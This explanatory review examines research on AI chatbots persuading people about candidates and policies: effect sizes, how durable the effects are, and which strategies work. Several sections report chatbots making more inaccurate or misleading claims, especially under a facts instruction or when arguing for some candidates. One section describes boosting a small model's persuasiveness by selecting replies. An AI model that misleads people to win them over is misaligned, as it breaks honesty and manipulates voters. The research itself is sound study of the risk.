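In the US, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one. Neither increase differed significantly between Harris supporters and Trump supporters, which seems at first to contradict the finding that the two groups' preferences moved by different amounts.

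The researchers suggest that the chatbots gained votes from the two groups in different ways. Besides Harris and Trump, participants could choose a third-party candidate or say that they wouldn't vote. Harris's share rises by 2 points among Trump supporters if 2 in every 100 of them switch to her, and by 2 points among her own supporters if 2 in every 100 of them had planned to stay home but decide to vote for her. Each switch helps her campaign more, because it changes the margin between her and Trump by two votes, while a new Harris voter changes it by one.

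This explanation is plausible, but Harris and Trump supporters may not have moved by similar amounts. The estimated difference between the two groups in how much Harris gained was only −0.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 1.7, so one group could easily have moved twice as much as the other without the experiment detecting it.

Comparing the two chatbots with each other would also show similar effects among Trump and Harris voters even if only opponents moved, so similar effects are not evidence that a chatbot rallied its supporters. Suppose each chatbot wins over 3 in every 100 of the other candidate's voters and has no effect on its own side. Among Trump voters, Harris's share is 3 points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one, because the pro-Harris chatbot won three people over. Among Harris voters, the difference is also 3 points, because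 three people left her after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that in Canada and Poland, vote choice shifted by roughly 10 percentage points among people who had not initially backed the chatbot's candidate. This is much stronger evidence of conversion than a small average shift in preference. A referee had asked how many people crossed the midpoint of the preference scale, and the researchers reported vote choice instead.

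The size of the effect in Poland also depended on the question. For the first round of the election, which had several candidates, the gap between the chatbots was 9.5 points in support for Trzaskowski and 6.3 in support for Nawrocki. When participants imagined a runoff between the two, the gaps grew to 11.4 and 13.3. A conversation can make someone prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski while a third candidate remains their first choice.

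### A ballot measure gave a cleaner test

Unlike the others, the Massachusetts experiment had a neutral comparison group, which talked with a chatbot that argued for cats over dogs. The experiment concerned a 2024 ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs, so participants couldn't rely on a party label next to the options. The researchers divided 501 people by their initial support for the measure on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong opponents (below 20) talked with either a chatbot that argued for the measure or the neutral one. Strong supporters (above 80) talked with either a chatbot that argued against the measure or the neutral one. People in between heard the case for or against the measure.

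Strong opponents who heard the case for legalization ended 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents who talked about cats. Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended 5.6 points less supportive than their comparison group. In the middle group, support differed by 22.7 points between people who talked to the chatbot arguing for legalization and those who talked to the one arguing against it, so this gap combines the effects of both arguments.

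Most of this change probably came from people moderating their views without switching sides. According to the regression, a strong opponent who began at 10 would end at about 11 after the conversation about cats and at about 25 after hearing the case for legalization. She would still oppose the measure, but much less strongly. A strong supporter who began at 95 would end at about 93 after the conversation about cats and 87 after hearing the case against.

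The estimate for strong opponents is imprecise because there were only 99 of them (95% confidence interval: 6.0 to 23.7 points). The researchers removed a comment that opponents were easier to move than supporters after the difference failed a correction for multiple tests. The experiment is still the study's best evidence that a chatbot can move people with firm views toward the other side, because neither drift nor an opposing chatbot can explain the gaps. It can't show whether chatbots reinforce firm views, since nobody with such a view talked with a chatbot that shared it.

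Strong opponents also became 17.2 points more favourable to legalizing psychedelics in general, but their views on cannabis did not detectably change.

Weaker partisanship may not fully explain the larger effects in Massachusetts. People had probably heard much less about this measure than about Harris and Trump, and the chatbots didn't have to persuade them about a person they already liked or disliked. The chatbots also had much larger effects in the Canadian and Polish elections than in the US presidential election, even though both were highly partisan.

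### How much of the effect lasted

The researchers surveyed 84% of the US participants again, on average 41 days after the conversation. They estimate that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained, along with 39% of the change in likelihood of voting among Harris supporters and 44% among Trump supporters. When they assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original position, the estimate for preference fell to 25%.

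The researchers calculated these percentages by relating each person's change right after the conversation to their change a month later. With that method, inconsistent answers can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a participant whose true preference is 60 carelessly answers 70 at the start, then answers 60 both right after the conversation and a month later. Her 10-point change appears to last in full, although the chatbot never persuaded her. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but that doesn't remove the problem. They also used simulations to support their method, but the simulations assumed the answers before and just after the conversation contained no such errors.

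Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem, but the results are less clear. The gap in preference was about 26% of its original size, roughly three-quarters of a point, and was not statistically significant. The gaps in likelihood of voting weren't significant either. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, but the pro-Trump chatbot had no detectable lasting effect on the share choosing Trump.

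Vargiu and Nai take the follow-up as evidence against the view that the shifts were too fleeting to matter. It does suggest that some persuasion lasted, but the often-repeated figure of one third is less certain than it sounds. The researchers also told participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid influencing real votes, so the experiment provides no evidence about what people did at the polls.

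The size of any effect in a real campaign would also depend on who agrees to talk. The researchers warn that opponents, who moved the most, may be especially hard to bring into a conversation with the other side's chatbot. In Canada and Poland, people who trusted AI more tended to move further, so volunteers for AI studies may be easier to persuade than other voters.

### Claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate

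Lin and colleagues used a separate AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. Statements for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than statements for Harris. The gap shrank from about 35 points at the start of a conversation to about 9 by the last message. Statements for Poilievre and Nawrocki were also less accurate than those for their rivals, but only by about 5 and 6 points. In Massachusetts, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two sides.

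The US gap also appeared in 12 other language models. The researchers had them write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and every model's statements for Trump were less accurate than its statements for Harris. To check the accuracy ratings, the researchers had the AI system assess 207 online articles that professional fact-checkers had already judged. It agreed with the fact-checkers' average more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also tended to agree with the system's verdicts on 80 statements from the experiment.

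Some low scores reflect one-sidedness as well as factual error. A claim that Harris supported Medicare for All, a proposal for government health insurance, scored 25 because she had dropped the policy. A claim that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to strong growth also scored 25, partly because it left out trends that began under Barack Obama and so gave Trump too much credit for growth that did occur. The scores are therefore a better guide to how misleading the messages were than to how many false statements they contained.

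The less accurate chatbots were no more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot had, if anything, a slightly smaller effect than the pro-Harris one, and the researchers found no association between a conversation's accuracy and how much it persuaded the participant. But they did not randomly vary accuracy, so they can't rule out that false claims helped in some conversations and hurt in others.

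## Do AI arguments on policy issues move people who start out opposed?

Chatbots arguing about policy have moved opponents much further than chatbots arguing for Harris or Trump. In the largest study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot ended up about 15 points closer to its position on a 100-point scale. In an experiment that counted how many people switched sides, conversations won over roughly 12 to 19 of every 100 opponents, depending on the model. It is less clear whether opponents are easier to persuade than people who already agree, because those who agree have less room to move.

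### The largest study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant answered three questions about a randomly assigned issue and explained their view in writing. In the treatment group, a chatbot then argued for a position the researchers had fixed in advance, so some people heard a case for their own view and others heard a case against it.

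The chatbot moved participants by 9.4 points on average and moved those who initially disagreed with its position by 15.2 points, so the rest must have moved less. If 40% of participants initially disagreed, for example, the others moved by about 5.5 points. A shift of 15.2 points is enough to change a mild opponent's position to agreement, but someone who began at 25 would end at about 40 and still disagree.

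The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if it combined the most effective methods they had tested. They built a statistical model that predicted persuasion from the language model used, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant, then measured the actual effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, which was 69% and 74% larger than in the average conversation. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive therefore did more than reinforce views people already held. The 26.5-point figure is much less certain than the 15.2-point average among opponents, because it comes from only some of the 500 conversations. These 500 conversations also contained a larger share of inaccurate claims.

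Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The written messages still moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on conversation.

### Model size and training

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training adding about 1.6 points. The pattern was clearest among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had trained by their own methods.

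Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation, sometimes affected persuasiveness more than model size did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive by training a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's view the most. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. This added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the companies' own models. But it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People who want a persuasive chatbot therefore don't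 need access to the largest models, and the companies that run those models can't stop them from using one.

### How many opponents change sides?

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues came closer to counting people who switched sides, in an experiment with 6,157 Americans. Participants first had to say whether they supported or opposed either a $15 minimum wage or in-state tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. About four in five then talked with a chatbot that argued against their view, and the rest watched an unrelated video. When the outcome was measured as a yes-or-no answer, the effect was 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4, 14.7 for Gemini 3, 15.6 for GPT-5 and 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

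Because every participant initially disagreed with the chatbot, these figures are close to a count of people who switched sides. How close depends on neutral answers, which participants could give only after the conversation. In an earlier experiment on the tuition policy, the researchers counted any support as a yes and grouped neutral answers with opposition. If they used the same rule throughout the November experiment, becoming neutral counted as being persuaded for people who had supported a policy but not for those who had opposed it. They do not say whether they reversed the rule when the chatbot argued against a policy.

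When Velez and colleagues treated support for universal basic income (UBI) as a ballot, they counted neutral answers as votes against the proposal, whichever side the chatbot had argued for. Part of their 21-point effect may therefore come from supporters who became undecided.

Forcing people to choose a side at the start also means that some of those counted as opponents are only weakly opposed. One participant whom Chen and colleagues had classed as an opponent of the tuition policy told the chatbot they were "on the fence". If someone like that becomes a supporter, calling it a "conversion" overstates the change, because they were undecided to begin with.

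Tests of newer models have found similar results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on British policy issues. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters.

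Some mild opponents would have given a different answer the second time anyway, so the 48% is not a treatment effect. The 16.5-percentage-point difference between AI and human persuaders is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. But it understates the effect of talking with an AI, since the human persuaders changed minds too.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

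In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared slightly older chatbots with a 43-second video in which a person argued for the tuition policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. All participants heard arguments for the policy, whatever they already believed. Existing supporters were already counted as a yes, so most of the gain must have come from people who were opposed or undecided.

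The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study, in which an advertisement against the increase had an effect of 9.7 points. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the estimate fell to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

These results show that a long conversation with a chatbot moves more people than a short video advertisement, if people are willing to have the conversation. The conversations could last more than eight minutes, so the results don't establish that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute of attention.

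### Why were arguments for Democratic positions more persuasive?

All four models in the November experiment had larger effects when they argued for a policy than against it, and supporting the policy was the more Democratic position on both issues. Averaged over the two issues, the models' effects ranged from 16.9 to 26.2 percentage points toward the Democratic position and from 7.9 to 11.9 toward the Republican one. Neutral answers can't explain this gap, because if the researchers didn't reverse their rule for counting them, it was easier to count as persuaded toward the Republican position, which would have made the gap look smaller.

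The pattern is much less consistent when the issues are separated. The table gives the simple average of the four models' effects.

| Chatbot's argument | Effect on yes-or-no answer (percentage points) | Effect on five-point scale (points) |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 25 | 0.73 |
| Against in-state tuition | 7 | 0.24 |
| For the $15 minimum wage | 17 | 0.43 |
| Against the $15 minimum wage | 13 | 0.64 |

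Most of the asymmetry comes from the tuition policy. On the minimum wage, the difference in yes-or-no answers is small enough to be due to chance, and on the five-point scale the direction reverses, with supporters moving about one and a half times as far as opponents. Many supporters probably went from strong to mild support, which is a full point on the scale but still a yes. Whether the chatbots argued better for or against the minimum wage therefore depends on whether softening people's views matters more than changing their answers.

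Chen and colleagues suggest four possible explanations for the overall asymmetry. The models may argue better for Democratic positions, conservatives may be easier to persuade, the conservatives on Prolific may be unusual, or the result may be specific to these two issues. The minimum wage results make the last explanation more plausible, as does the UBI experiment, in which one open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22. However, UBI has had backers in both parties, so it is a weak test of whether arguments for one party's positions are stronger.

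Better experiments could separate these explanations. If the choice of issues is responsible, the asymmetry should disappear across a large, politically balanced set of issues. If the participants are unusual, it should shrink in a random sample of the population. If arguments written by skilled advocates from both parties produced the same asymmetry, the models' abilities would be an unlikely cause.

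It is harder to tell whether conservatives are easier to persuade, because the people who oppose a policy are never the same people who support it. One solution is to have each participant discuss several issues, including some where they disagree with their party. A conservative might hear a left-wing argument she disagrees with on one issue and a right-wing argument she disagrees with on another. If conservatives are easier to persuade in general, they should move further than liberals in both cases. If the left-wing arguments are stronger, they should move both groups further than the right-wing arguments do.

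### Are opponents easier to move than supporters?

The effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, against 9.4 points for everyone. Some of this difference could arise even if opponents are no easier to persuade, because supporters have less room to move up the 100-point scale. Suppose an argument is strong enough to move anyone by 20 points. A supporter who starts at 90 can rise only 10. If that supporter's answer would have drifted a little toward the middle without the argument, the argument's effect is slightly more than 10 points, but still less than 20.

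| Starting score | Comparison group ends at | Treatment group ends at | Change from start | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 54 | +24 | 20 |
| 90 | 88 | 100 (108 if the scale allowed it) | +10 | 12 |

A before-and-after comparison makes the argument look 14 points more effective on opponents than on supporters. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the drift and reduces the difference to 8 points. The argument was equally strong for both opponents and supporters, so the remaining 8 points are also an artefact, caused by the scale's limit of 100. No comparison group can remove this part, because its members never get close enough to 100 for the limit to matter.

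The 15.2-point effect among opponents is sound evidence that chatbots move people who disagree with them. The comparison with supporters may be unfair, because supporters who already score near the top of the scale have little room to move, but this ceiling can't account for the shift among opponents.

A rough calculation suggests that the ceiling isn't the whole explanation either. If supporters' starting scores were spread evenly between 50 and 100, and an argument raised each score by 15.2 points or to 100, whichever came first, the average shift would be about 13 points. If half of them instead moved by twice as much and the other half not at all, the average would still be nearly 11. Assuming that 20% to 50% of participants initially disagreed, the actual shift among the rest was probably between 4 and 8 points. The ceiling could explain such a small shift only if many supporters started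 very close to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to avoid this in their first set of conversations by choosing ten positions with moderate public support.

As in the earlier example using Bayes' rule, an opponent can move more points than a supporter who gives the evidence the same weight, because the supporter is already closer to full agreement. So even a real difference in points doesn't mean that opponents are more open-minded.

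In the UBI experiment, everyone heard an argument against their own view. The open conversation moved people with the most extreme views slightly less, if anything, than people nearer the middle, even though they had the most room to move toward the chatbot's position. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the result depends on how they ran the analysis, but it provides no evidence that firm opponents are especially easy to persuade.

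The choice of scale may also matter, since supporters moved further than opponents when Guess and Coppock asked about the minimum wage in dollars. Asking the same question in a chatbot experiment would be a better test than using a 100-point scale, on which many supporters start near the top and can't move much higher.

In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who initially agreed less with the position. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who already agreed may have had less room to change.

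### How long the changes last

After a month, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained for the ten selected positions and 42% for the wider set of issues. These figures combine opponents and supporters, so they don't show whether opponents return to their original views faster. If opponents' shifts faded at about the same rate, roughly 6 of their 15.2 points would remain.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors surveyed 2,782 people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

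The small effect that remained helps address a common worry about survey experiments, that participants may only be telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. The researchers argue that such politeness is unlikely to last for months. It could still explain some of the immediate effect, but not all of it.

### What paid conversations without party labels leave unknown

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in paid research, and the researchers chose the subject. In the British study, people could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so they were apparently willing to keep talking about politics once they had started. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run the study, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* acknowledges that it is unclear whether people would choose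 to have such conversations outside a survey.

In a study by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot quietly argued against participants' views on universal basic income over eight weeks, whenever the subject fit into an ordinary conversation. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of one open conversation about basic income, and the subject never came up for 40% of participants.

The chatbots also argued without identifying themselves with a party. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased toward the party they opposed, its persuasive effect fell by 28%. A chatbot that people associate with the opposing party may therefore persuade them less than experiments without such a warning suggest.

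The main results also group people by their initial view of the issue rather than by party, so the 15.2-point effect among opponents probably includes some people who moved toward their own party's usual position. The 2026 study comes closest to filling this gap. In that study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. But that doesn't show that supporters of every party moved equally far.

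## What makes an AI argument work on the other side: shared values, tailoring or facts?

The chatbots that moved opponents on policy issues used many kinds of argument at once, so their overall effects don't show which kind persuaded people. Researchers have tried instructing AI systems to appeal to the audience's values, tailor messages to the individual, or supply a lot of facts. In the largest experiment, facts worked best, tailoring helped only slightly, and telling the AI to appeal to values did worse than giving it no advice. But that ranking doesn't hold for every model, and appeals to shared values have a better record when people write them.

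### Moral reframing, step by step

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's values, whether or not the speaker shares them. It usually relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care for others and protection from harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which includes disgust at contamination. In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity.

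Suppose an environmental campaigner wants conservatives to support stricter limits on factory pollution. Her first draft argues from harm, describing ruined forests and dying coral reefs and appealing to our duty to care for nature. To reframe it, she keeps the policy but appeals to a value her readers probably hold more strongly, such as purity. The policy has a real connection to purity because factories release chemicals into drinking water. Her new draft therefore describes filthy rivers and contaminated taps and calls on the country to clean them up. A patriotic version would describe the same rivers as part of a homeland that loyal citizens should defend. All three drafts support the same policy, but with different reasons and facts.

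Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, tested environmental arguments based on purity. They first had assistants rate the moral content of 51 environmental videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles from 0 to 6. Harm and care scored highest, averaging 3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the articles, while purity averaged 2.21 and 1.24. Most public argument about the environment therefore appealed to values that liberals hold more strongly.

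They then randomly assigned 308 Americans to read about harm to the environment, contamination of the environment, or the history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals' attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups. Among people who read about contamination, liberals' and conservatives' attitudes did not differ significantly.

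The estimates for "conservatives" describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. That is about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), only slightly right of the scale's midpoint. The messages and their pictures also differed in more than their moral values. Contaminated drinking water threatens readers more directly than a barren coral reef does, and that threat could have persuaded people who care little about purity.

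### Reframing on other issues

People seldom reframe arguments to fit the other side's values without being told to. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives. Persuasive writers had a chance to win $50. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, while 34% contradicted one. Of 84 conservatives who tried to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, only 8% appealed to liberal values.

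In later experiments, the researchers wrote the reframed articles themselves and compared them with articles that made more typical moral arguments. The table shows how much more support the reframed article produced among the people it was aimed at, with support measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position | Typical argument | Reframed argument | Audience | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
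| Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) | Fairness | Purity | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Loyalty and authority | Fairness | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Fairness | Loyalty | Conservatives | 0.58 |

The typical argument could have produced these differences by putting people off, even if the reframed one persuaded nobody. The marriage experiment addressed this with a comparison group that read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty argument, which presented same-sex couples as patriotic Americans, were 0.52 points more supportive than that group (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.02). Reframing therefore probably persuaded them, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

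Reframing can also have harmful side effects. The purity argument for health care was that uninsured people mean more unclean and infected Americans. This could win support for the policy by encouraging disgust at the people it would help.

Other teams have had mixed results. As Feinberg and Willer report, Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013) found that messages based on loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effects persisted over 14 weeks. Day and colleagues (2014) found effects on several issues, but only among conservatives and not in every experiment. Their one-sentence messages may have been too short to work.

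### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing relies on listening and personal stories more than on argument. A canvasser asks for the voter's opinion without judging it, asks about relevant experiences, and tells a story about someone the issue affects. The canvasser then encourages the voter to see the issue from that person's point of view.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested the method in South Florida, where 56 canvassers visited 501 voters. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In their later experiments, conversations containing only arguments did not change attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants, but conversations that also included an exchange of stories did.

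AI systems can reproduce some of this effect. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

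Attitudes changed most when the AI asked about a participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI then told a story about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information did not predict change. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign these sequences, and people who readily admit that they lack experience may already be easier to persuade.

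Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, used a simpler system to address prejudice against transgender people. Their social media chatbot detected what a person was talking about and sent relevant information and stories that people had written in advance. The estimated effects were positive after statistical adjustments. But participants dropped out of the treatment and comparison groups at different rates, so the people who remained in the two groups may not have been comparable. When the researchers allowed for the answers the missing people might have given, the range of possible effects included zero.

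### Comparing strategies directly

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their chatbots one of eight instructions for each conversation. Six recommended a particular approach: facts and evidence, deep canvassing, storytelling, moral reframing, showing that other people agree, or techniques from parliamentary debates. The seventh described all six approaches and let the model choose. The eighth only told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

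The chatbot moved people by 10.60 points on average when instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.34 points under the basic instruction. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. These averages include people who already agreed with the chatbot, so they don't show which approach worked best on people who disagreed.

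The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because an instruction changes much more than the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

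Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average. Some models received participants' initial views and their written reasons, and others also received details such as age, education, ideology and party. No method added more than one point. Even a chatbot without this information can respond to what a person has just typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having the information in advance. The total benefit of adapting to a person could be larger.

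Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different design. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of Americans in two experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on political topics in schools. Participants in the treatment groups got one of the following:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to their background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for its position
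- a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change

Most of these treatments moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as the British study's 0.43 points.

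Motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments in these interviews, so the result fits the idea that information matters. Direct conversation did no better than a single message, which is harder to explain because conversation had a clear advantage in Britain. The researchers told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens persuade each other, which may have made it less persuasive.

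### Why some studies find bigger gains from tailoring

Two well-known studies reported more encouraging results for tailored messages, but they measured different things.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write five short speeches for climate action, each based on one moral foundation. The loyalty speech called on people to stand up for the people and places they love. The researchers asked 192 people to divide 100 points among the speeches based on how persuasive they were. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech that matched, but there was no such pattern for purity or care.

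Such ratings are a poor guide to whether minds change. Even someone who rejects climate action entirely must hand out all 100 points. In a stricter experiment, 320 people each read either the fairness speech or the loyalty speech. They rated a speech as more effective when it matched their politics, but the match had no significant effect on how much they said they would donate to the politician.

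The military spending experiment also shows that persuasiveness ratings can exaggerate the difference between two arguments' effects. Liberals rated the fairness argument 0.93 points more persuasive than the loyalty and authority argument, but their support for military spending differed by only 0.52 points between the two.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion during structured debates. The researchers randomly assigned 900 Americans to argue for or against propositions such as requiring school uniforms, regardless of their own views. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic details about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation.

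When GPT-4 had personal details about participants, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked those details. For example, if 30% of people reached a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would do so after debating GPT-4 with the details. Without them, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. Having the details did not help human debaters.

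The debate format makes this result hard to compare with the others. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move toward the side they had to defend, perhaps because arguing for it persuaded them. Tailoring may have helped GPT-4 overcome this effect, which doesn't arise when people only read a message. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, GPT-4 also sometimes argued for what a participant already believed. A shift toward GPT-4's side could then be reinforcement, so the study can't show how well tailoring works on people who disagree.

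Argyle and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether tailoring helps, because they measured people's attitudes before and after they heard an argument against their own views. They found no clear benefit from tailoring. But they caution that they tested only one kind, and that some information that is harder to obtain than demographics might help more.

### Facts don't help every model

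Chen and colleagues told newer models either to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in Britain, or simply to persuade. The facts instruction had no overall advantage across the models. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over the minimum wage and in-state tuition.

| Model | Experiment | Plain instruction | Facts instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
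| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. The evidence for the decline is stronger, since GPT models became much less persuasive in both experiments and GPT-5 lost nearly half its effect. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.7 points in August, but each of its two estimates had a standard error of 1.2 points.

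To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not produce significantly more attitude change. Urging people to act, such as by signing a petition, was the strategy most strongly linked to change. GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Appeals to moral values were also linked to more change, while direct rebuttals were linked to less.

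These links may not be causal. A chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind, and more likely to rebut someone who is resisting. These tendencies would produce the same links even if the strategies had no effect.

The choice of issues, as well as the choice of models, may explain the disagreement with the British results. Many Americans already know the main arguments about the minimum wage, so more facts may add little. Hackenburg and colleagues tested hundreds of issues, including many that participants had probably thought about much less. Testing the same models on familiar and obscure issues would show whether familiarity matters.

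Lin and colleagues also concluded that facts help, after telling some of their election chatbots not to use them. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general. If so, a chatbot might be less persuasive for that reason, rather than because it lacked facts.

### More facts, less accuracy

Telling a chatbot to use facts can also make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate 466,769 claims from their conversations, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. The facts instruction also lowered GPT-4.5's share, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

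The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, about 30% of them inaccurate. The average for all conversations was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, which did not significantly change its persuasiveness. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

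In another test, training models on successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models detectably less persuasive. A persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't have to be inaccurate. But developers who reward only persuasion may end up with more false claims, even without asking for them.

### Did reframing fail, or did the models do it badly?

The British results show that telling those models to reframe their arguments was a poor way to make them more persuasive on average, but not that reframing fails with opponents. Feinberg and Willer compared reframed arguments with other moral arguments or unrelated articles, never with an argument full of evidence. An appeal to purity could therefore persuade conservatives more than an appeal to harm, and a long list of facts could persuade them more than either.

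Telling the chatbot to reframe its arguments probably also changed how much information it gave. Less persuasive instructions tended to produce fewer checkable claims, so appealing to someone's values may have helped, but too little to make up for the missing facts.

A chatbot also needs information about its audience's values. Without a profile, it had to infer these from what participants typed, and party or ideology is only a rough guide. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) treats values as varying even among people with similar politics, and finds that arguments in online discussions tend to be more persuasive when the two people's values align. A chatbot that appeals to a typical conservative's values could therefore miss what matters to the conservative it is talking to.

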